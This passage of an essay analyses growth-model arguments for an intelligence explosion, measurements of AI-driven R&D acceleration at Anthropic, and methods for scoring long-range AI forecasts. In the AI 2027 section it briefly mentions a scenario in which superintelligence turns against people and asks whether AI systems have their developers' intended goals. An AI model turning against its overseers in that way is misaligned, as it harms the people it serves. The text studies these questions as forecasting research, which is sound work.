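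Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, that factor is 0.933, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 times the length of the first, because 1/(1 − 0.933) is about 15. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last.

| With β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
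|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 93% | 100% | 107% |
| Time for a thousandfold improvement, in first doublings | 7.5 | 10 | 14 |
| Time for infinitely many doublings, in first doublings | 15 | Never | Never |

Yudkowsky's chain reaction has the same threshold of 1 and dies out below it. His picture needs correcting, because under the equation, software with a ratio of 0.8 keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

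The two paths are also hard to tell apart at first. If the first doubling takes six months, the first three take about 17 months if the ratio is 1.2 and about 19 months if it is 0.8. Researchers would need very good measurements to tell from that difference whether an explosion was coming.

The equation also makes earlier positions comparable. Bostrom's assumptions amount to setting λ at 1 and β at zero, so ideas never become harder to find and an explosion is certain. If recalcitrance stays constant instead, λ and β are both 1 and growth is only exponential. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion and point out that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent it.

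### What the equation leaves out

The most important omission is computing power, which AI researchers need to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on work other than final training runs. If a thousand AI researchers have to share the chips that ten people used before, most of them will be waiting. Extra labour would then help less and less, and growth could slow even if λ/β had once been above 1.

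Better software may also need more computing power to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in AI algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the level of the software, and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, further improvements in software don't increase capability until T grows. But developers may have found methods that suit large runs only because they expected large runs. If so, a company short of chips might look for and find methods that suit smaller runs.

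AI may also help with only part of the work. This is Thorstad's third objection, which the following example quantifies. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total computing falls to 50.5% of its original level, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of rapid progress that ends when the other process becomes the bottleneck.

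*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting speedup in research. If companies need at least a month to train and adopt each new system, infinitely many generations cannot fit into a finite time, whatever λ and β are.

One omitted factor, an economic feedback loop, would instead make acceleration more likely. Better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips and data, and these improve AI further. Growth could therefore accelerate even if software research alone would not be enough.

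### How far the estimates disagree

Nobody needs to know λ and β separately to estimate their ratio. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just made up for the greater difficulty of finding ideas. Then λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, which gives:

λ/β = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

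The ratio is therefore the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

This calculation weakens Thorstad's use of Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, so capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Ideas for better chips became harder to find, but far too slowly to prevent acceleration if research effort had grown in proportion to chip capacity. Research effort grew more slowly than that because a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much research. Thorstad's fifth objection, that ability grows more slowly than the resources behind it, is therefore more damaging to the hypothesis than his second.

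For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled each year, based on the growth of companies' staff and chips. Estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which puts the ratio λ/β between about 0.4 and 2.1. They use threefold a year, which makes the ratio exactly 1.

They also replace the assumption that research labour grows in proportion to software quality with two quantities that people can try to measure. The full condition becomes:

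(λ/β) × (growth in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (growth in AI capability from better software) > 1

The measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, growth is self-sustaining when those 4.5 points also double research effort, which requires each point to increase research effort by about 15%.

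Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score has raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than the company's February 2025 model. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, but by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point compounded over 16 points. The researchers conclude that feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

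This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. The last column below keeps their other figures fixed and gives the strength of the whole loop, which must exceed 1:

| Estimate of software progress | Improvement a year | λ/β | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Pretraining, the figure they use | 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
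| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.2 |

(Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.)

With the highest estimate, the same calculation implies that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. But the fourfold gain is probably too high, as the researchers say, and a twofold gain would lower even that row's result to about 0.6. In a note on the paper, two authors who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" (METR, 2026).

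Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger. Much of the gap could come from the figure used for how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use a fourfold gain, while technical workers in a survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. With the survey figures, the loop would need to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

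Naam's main evidence is that AI does much worse at real research than on benchmarks. Without human help, AI succeeded 80% of the time on OpenAI's internal research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Based on benchmarks, he would have expected that success rate on tasks of about four hours. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own. This is good evidence against full automation today, but AI can speed up research a great deal while people still correct its mistakes.

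Other evidence concerns diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower ones. METR tested agents on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Earlier entries had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents*, people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain, and six AI models working alone contributed little. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found the price of each unit of AI progress rising.

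The same essay describes the opposing argument of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster. He points out that AI went from failing at simple addition to solving major mathematical problems in about three years, and thinks AI research is similar to mathematics because machines can check many of the results. The comparison is strongest for tasks such as making a program run faster, where a test gives a clear answer within minutes. It is weaker for choosing which large experiment to run, since a company may wait months for the result and can't afford many attempts.

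### Measurements inside Anthropic

These arguments rely mostly on public data, but AI companies know much more about their own progress. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version. The company's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

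Alongside that review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of the acceleration itself. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range for the true figure was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

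The best single estimate, 1.9 times, comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

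METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster and so could not explain the acceleration. Its researchers guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

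Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where they estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In principle, a twelvefold gain on some tasks is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long.

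Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that speeds up while outside inputs, such as staff and chips, stay fixed, so a doubling of pace is not enough to show it. METR showed that training compute had not started growing faster, but did not show that it had stopped growing. AI companies have also been spending much more on running AI for their own researchers. In a chart described by Willison (2026), OpenAI's daily spending per researcher rises from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The pace of progress could double because of such spending and then level off when the spending does.

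The finding still counts against one sceptical argument. Naam could say in September that the public data contained no sign of faster progress, but METR found such a sign after including unreleased models. Its researchers also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

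### Claims dropped and claims restated

Sixty years of argument about an intelligence explosion have changed what people disagree about, but have not established whether one will happen. Good treated the explosion as a consequence of machines that could design machines, while Cunningham and colleagues treat it as one possible result, depending on quantities that companies could measure. They list the data they would like, including how much companies spend on experiments and how much each new model speeds up research.

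Several claims have not survived in the growth models:

- Good's "unquestionably" has gone, because self-improving machines can also lead to steady or slowing growth.
- So has the assumption that full automation of research is enough. Cunningham and colleagues separate automation from acceleration, since either can occur without the other.
- Bostrom's assumption that improvement becomes easier as machines become more intelligent has given way to estimates of how quickly it becomes harder.
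- On the sceptical side, falling research productivity no longer counts as a sufficient objection, because a ratio above 1 is compatible with it.

Later writers have restated other claims in new terms. Patel's comparison with mathematics supports the same hope as Chalmers's example of Turing, but with better evidence that machines can make rapid gains. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. That question is now partly about *narrow* acceleration, in which AI improves quickly at AI research but not at most other work, and nobody has settled it in either form.

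The term "recursive self-improvement" has also become less clear. According to METR's note on the economics paper, some people use it for any contribution of AI to its own development, while others reserve it for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential progress. Recursive self-improvement has already happened only under the first definition. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term because of this ambiguity.

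Much of the progress came from economists outside the singularity literature, who supplied most of the methods for studying a question raised by people worried about an explosion. Yudkowsky asked for a formal curve of returns in 2013, but Jones had already published a suitable equation in 1995 for a different purpose. Philippe Aghion and co-authors applied growth theory to AI in 2017, and Thorstad draws on their work, as do Cunningham and colleagues.

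The newest evidence may be hard to build on. Grace could correct Armstrong and Sotala because they had published their spreadsheet. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check and promised a separate analysis from Anthropic. Until the company releases more of the data, a mistake like the one Grace found could go unnoticed.

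## Whether short-range results can test long-range views

Someone with a view about 2100 can work out what it implies about 2030 and have that prediction scored instead. The method relies on *indicators*, near-term events that would change a forecaster's estimate of how likely a distant event is. If it works, a long-range view can gain or lose support every few years, long before anyone knows whether it is true.

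### What an indicator tests

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance of happening by 2100 and gives an indicator a 30% chance of happening by 2030. She says that if the indicator occurs, she will raise her estimate of the disaster to 25%. A consistent forecaster's estimate must equal the average of her possible later ones, so these numbers also determine what she must think if it doesn't occur:

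0.10 = 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × x

Solving for x gives 0.025/0.70, or about 3.6%. So if seeing the indicator would raise the forecaster's estimate, not seeing it must lower her estimate. If she would stay at 10% without it, her estimate today would have to be 14.5%. The equation also means that seeing the indicator could raise her estimate to no more than 33%, even if the disaster could happen only after the indicator.

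In 2030, her 30% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.49 if the indicator has occurred and 0.09 if it hasn't. With enough forecasts of this kind, we could tell whether she is good at predicting indicators. But those scores wouldn't test her view that the indicator makes the disaster more likely. A second forecaster who also says 10% and 30%, but thinks the two events are unrelated, would get the same score. If the indicator occurs, she will raise her forecast of the disaster to 25% and he will keep his at 10%, and nothing either of them has seen will show who is right. To test the link, we would need to know how often such disasters follow such indicators, which requires past cases or a wait until 2100.

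People can also check whether she changes her estimate as promised. If the indicator doesn't occur and she still says 10% in 2031, she should be able to say what else she has learned. This check tests her consistency rather than her view of the disaster, but it makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

An indicator is more informative when rival views imply different probabilities for it. Suppose an observer is evenly divided between one view that implies a 60% chance of the indicator occurring and another that implies a 20% chance. If it occurs, the observer's confidence in the first view should rise to 75%, and if it doesn't, it should fall to 33%. This works only if the views do imply those probabilities, and most views about 2100 imply nothing definite about 2030 without auxiliary assumptions of the kind Lakatos described.

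### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a large attempt to find out whether short-range accuracy shows whose long-range views to trust. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. Over four months and four stages, the participants forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

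The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, although both had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments.

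Karger and colleagues consider this puzzling if the participants weighed evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and do so more when feedback on their accuracy is too distant to embarrass them. In support of this explanation, they found that people strongly worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones.

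A worried participant could explain the same pattern differently. Someone who thinks the danger will begin only with machines far more capable than any expected by 2030 should make ordinary forecasts for 2030 and extreme ones for 2100. Whichever explanation is right, the pattern weakens the indicator method, because if the two sides expect similar things in the next few years, no result from those years can show which side is right about the rest of the century.

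### Scoring the tournament's early questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of them concerned AI, and both groups had given the actual outcomes low probabilities:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
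| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models contributed to all four, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

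The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. A simple explanation is that the superforecasters expected less change, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI and more accurate on climate technology.

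Overall, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of the tournament's groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too small a gap to distinguish from chance. The institute also compared participants' scores with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found that all the correlations were close to zero, so neither side's long-range views were associated with greater accuracy.

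The questions may also have rewarded participants for always expecting the present to continue, a habit that would miss any break with the past, including a catastrophe. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

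More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' figure by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. When both sides consider an event unlikely, its absence is usually weak evidence for either view, so several years without a surprise may do little to settle a dispute.

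In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its repeated panel was substantially underestimating progress. This finding is more useful than another isolated surprise because the institute can check whether the same experts correct a persistent error and whether they also change their long-range forecasts. If they raise only their benchmark forecasts, they presumably think benchmark results are weak evidence about the long run.

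### Questions chosen to change minds

The tournament's organisers chose its questions to cover many subjects. Researchers can instead look for the questions whose answers would change people's minds most. To build a *conditional tree*, they ask a person which event would most change their mind, then what they would want to know next if it happened and if it didn't. In the earlier example, the forecaster says 25% after seeing the first indicator. She might then give a second indicator a 40% chance of occurring by 2045 and say that it would raise her estimate to 50%. Its absence would have to lower the estimate to about 8%.

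The numbers in a tree also show how informative a question is. The first indicator would move the forecaster's estimate up by 15 percentage points or down by 6.4, with an average squared movement of about 0.0096. Her current uncertainty, measured as in the AI surveys, is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. She therefore expects the indicator to remove about 11% of her uncertainty about the disaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to build question trees about human extinction from AI, which produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their views. On average, the questions due to resolve by 2030 were about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. However, this measure depends on the forecasters' own estimates of how each answer bears on extinction,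 so it shows which questions they think matter, and they could be wrong.

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree look for a test together. In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. They tried to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer. The answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of twenty.

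Even several such questions would leave most of the disagreement. If each closed 5% of the remaining gap, twenty of them would still leave over a third of it. The participants chose the questions themselves, so a poor choice of benchmarks by outsiders can't explain why so much disagreement would remain. They seem to disagree mainly about what will happen after 2030, or about how to interpret what happens before then.

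### Rewarding agreement

Researchers can use *reciprocal scoring* for questions that will not resolve within anyone's career. It rewards forecasters for agreeing with other careful forecasters. Researchers divide forecasters into groups that cannot see each other's answers, then score each person on how closely they predict the median forecast of another group, whose members face the same incentive. If everyone expects the others to look for the true answer, the best strategy is to look for it too, because independent groups are most likely to agree on that answer.

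Groups could also converge on the conventional opinion. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put a risk at 10% but expects the other group to say 1%. Reciprocal scoring rewards her for saying 1%, so the method may discard unusual knowledge when it is most valuable. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting forecasters share their arguments first, although months of discussion in the persuasion tournament changed few minds.

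Researchers can still test how well people know what others think without waiting for the outcome. Karger and colleagues found that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which suggests that they misjudged how widely others shared their concern. This does not show that their own estimates were too high, since the majority may be wrong. Reciprocal scoring can encourage people to take a distant question seriously, but only the outcome can show whether their shared answer is right.

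### Grading AI 2027

Some forecasters write a story about the future and later compare it with events. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating programming and then building superintelligence during 2027. In episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed scenario provides specific hypotheses, even when any one of them is unlikely.

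In February 2026, Lifland and lead author Daniel Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted:

| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
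| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% by 2.5 percentage points instead of the expected 13. Most of the descriptive predictions did better. One was that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and that the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

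The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the measurements. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep it from dominating. Weighting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75%. The measured pace also depends on which version of a prediction is used. The length of programming task that AI can complete with 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the authors' 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

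Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjusted the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the period from full automation of programming to superintelligence takes up 2027, so it begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. At 65% of the speed, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which would delay the period further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

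In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a working figure. The increase does not necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because the project had also dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where the score on SWE-bench Verified had fallen far short. The project also reported some clear misses, including that the Chinese government had not combined the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as it does in the scenario, and that a survey measure of public concern about AI had not risen as predicted.

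The grades had little effect on the authors' views. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for fully automated programming forward by one month because of them. He relied more on three other methods, which used programming speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. These methods gave similar dates. The authors mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing their numbers, but admitted they might still have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

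The grades so far also leave the most controversial part of the scenario untested. Trends in benchmarks and revenue can show whether companies are approaching automated programming at roughly the predicted speed, but not whether superintelligence would follow within a year or turn against people, as it does in the scenario. A commenter on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made a similar point that, until something goes badly wrong, people may be unable to grade claims about whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended, unlike claims about benchmark scores.

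The authors now also make their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the technical question from the political one, but if a government slows development, a missed date will no longer count against them. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a critic of the scenario, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. This contradicts the scenario, which makes it a good test, but the two sides would have to agree on what "meaningfully" means before the deadline.

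### The 2021 scenario and its rivals

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in August 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, more than a year before ChatGPT. An outside reader graded its predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
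| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

This is a good record for a story whose author did not expect every detail to come true. The share of completely correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. The grader spent only about an hour on the predictions and mostly relied on intuition. He had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society.

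Kokotajlo reviewed his own scenario in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly expected companies to shift from making models larger to letting them work longer before answering, and AI assistants to take off in 2026. But he had expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and AI propaganda to help divide Americans into separate online worlds. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as in the scenario.

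A correct prediction may provide little evidence for the theory behind it. Kokotajlo predicted that capable AI agents would appear in 2025, and they did. But he thought companies would create them by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, and companies instead trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. Someone who knew only that the prediction had come true might have trusted his account of how agents develop, which was wrong in this respect.

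The 2021 scenario also became well known partly because so much of it came true, which makes it a biased sample of predictions by people who expected rapid progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several of their failures, including a 60% forecast that an AI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's eight major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four open or too early to grade. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes later grading harder to skew.

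Forecasters can also be too cautious about the present year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checked ten January predictions five months before they were due. The forecast for the length of software task AI would complete by the end of the year already looked clearly too low by early March. The forecaster had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. They first judged that prediction wrong, then found the evidence more ambiguous. Forecasters may therefore have trouble determining the result of a prediction even within a single year.

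### From benchmarks to 2050

A survey that asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025 provides the best direct evidence on whether accuracy about benchmarks favours a particular long-range view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts for most benchmarks were close. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Revenue forecasts were much less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

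Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. Those who expected it later predicted the benchmark results slightly better, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 39% of the time. The survey therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's timeline. It is also a weak test of more sceptical views, because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040.

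People can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. The two differ crucially on how much closer better benchmark scores bring AI to doing real work, and a correct forecast of next year's scores can't settle that disagreement.

Suppose an observer in 2022 considered three views equally likely:

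- **A**: Benchmark scores will rise quickly, and AI will replace most workers by 2050.
- **B**: Benchmark scores will rise quickly, but AI will still be unable to replace most workers in 2050.
- **C**: Progress on benchmarks will soon stall, and AI will be unable to replace most workers in 2050.

Suppose A and B each give an 80% chance to rapid gains by 2026, and C gives 20%. If the three views start out equally likely and the gains occur, A and B each rise from 33% to 44%, and C falls to 11%. The observer should be more confident that AI will replace most workers by 2050, but only because C has become less likely. A and B are still equally likely, and more results of the same kind would not change that.

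The argument that benchmarks can inform views about 2050 is therefore strongest against people whose specific reason for doubt turned out to be wrong. Someone who expected AGI to take until 2080 because AI would still be bad at competition mathematics in 2025 has lost that reason. They may have others, but they can't keep the date and ignore the result.

The case against is strongest when rival views imply the same near-term predictions, as A and B do. Observers then need an indicator on which the views differ. Revenue is one candidate, because people who think benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness might expect customers to pay little for it. The three companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold during 2025, faster than even this optimistic group had predicted. That growth counts against the claim that high scores have no commercial value, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI can replace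 most workers, since customers will also pay for a tool that makes their employees somewhat faster.

One could also treat accuracy as a personal skill and trust the long-range forecasts of people who do well at short range. The persuasion tournament found no sign that this would favour either side, and Tetlock's 25-year results did not help narrow the estimates for a nuclear war by 2097. No one knows how quickly such a skill fades as forecasts reach further ahead, either. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav (2022) compared forecasts up to ten years ahead on two websites and estimated the range at which they would become no better than chance. One type of curve gave 3.6 years for one site and 18 years for the other, while another type gave 75 days or less for both.

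Part of the difficulty is that people ask different questions about different periods. niplav found that forecasts on a given question became more accurate as its resolution approached. But across questions, those that took longer to resolve tended to get slightly more accurate forecasts, perhaps because people ask about slow-moving things when they look further ahead. So a forecasting site's average accuracy at one and five years can't simply be extended to thirty.

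Checking the inputs of a long-range model is more promising, because some of them are already measurable. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. According to a later review by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by a commenter on the AI 2027 grading, she was close on company spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and the actual rate to a 243-fold one.

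Her estimate had come mainly from a study of progress on an easy image-recognition task, and later research found much faster progress on harder ones. Anyone using her model can now replace that number and see how much earlier the forecast date becomes. They still can't check her estimate of how much computing power is needed. As with Moravec's forecast, companies could reach the predicted amount and find that it is not enough.

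## How to judge a line of research before its predictions come due

Short-range results can correct parts of a long-range view, as they corrected Cotra's figure for algorithms, but they often leave its central claim untested. Funders and readers still have to decide which research deserves their money or trust, and they can base that decision partly on what researchers do when a prediction fails.

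### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos thought that one failed prediction seldom refutes a research programme, because its supporters can change an auxiliary assumption and keep the core. He called a programme *progressive* if such changes also produce new predictions, some of which come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain failures away.

Astronomy has an example of each. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. He calculated where the planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. He later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein eventually explained the irregularity by replacing Newton's theory. Le Verrier's two proposals were equally reasonable when he made them, and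 astronomers learned which was right only by looking for the planets.

Lakatos's standard is hard to apply to long-range forecasting because it depends on new predictions coming true, and most of the field's predictions can't be checked for decades. It also sets no deadline. A programme can degenerate for years and then recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. Tetlock and colleagues try to prevent this by having rival schools commit themselves before a study begins.

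### Reputational bets and scorecards

In the proposed adversarial collaborations, each side must be able to state the other's arguments to the other's satisfaction. It must agree in advance to limit its complaints about a study it helped design. It must also make a *reputational bet* by stating how likely it considers each result and how far each result would change its mind.

In their example, sceptics might give a 10% chance, and meliorists 50%, that experts will beat non-experts by an effect size above 0.3 on forecasts more than 25 years ahead. The effect size is the average gap between the two groups' scores, divided by how much that gap varies from question to question. If experts do that well, the result favours the meliorists by 5 to 1; otherwise, it favours the sceptics by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1.

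The two sides could also bet on the whole range of results. Tetlock and his colleagues imagine sceptics who expect an effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and meliorists who expect 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both expectations follow a bell curve, any result above about 0.11 favours the meliorists. A result of zero would favour the sceptics by less than 4 to 1, while a result of 0.4, which the proliferation experts achieved, would favour the meliorists by about 800 to 1. Sceptics risk more because they make the stronger claim. In practice, few people would change their minds that much after one study, since a hidden flaw would be a more likely explanation than such an extreme fluke. The figures for both sides are only illustrations, and no sceptic has yet agreed to them.

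Reviewers would then keep a *Lakatosian scorecard* with two grades. "Threat Deflection" measures how forcefully a school dismisses unwelcome findings. "Generativity" measures how actively it looks for explanations that lead to new discoveries. People who back out of a bet without giving a testable reason fail both grades.

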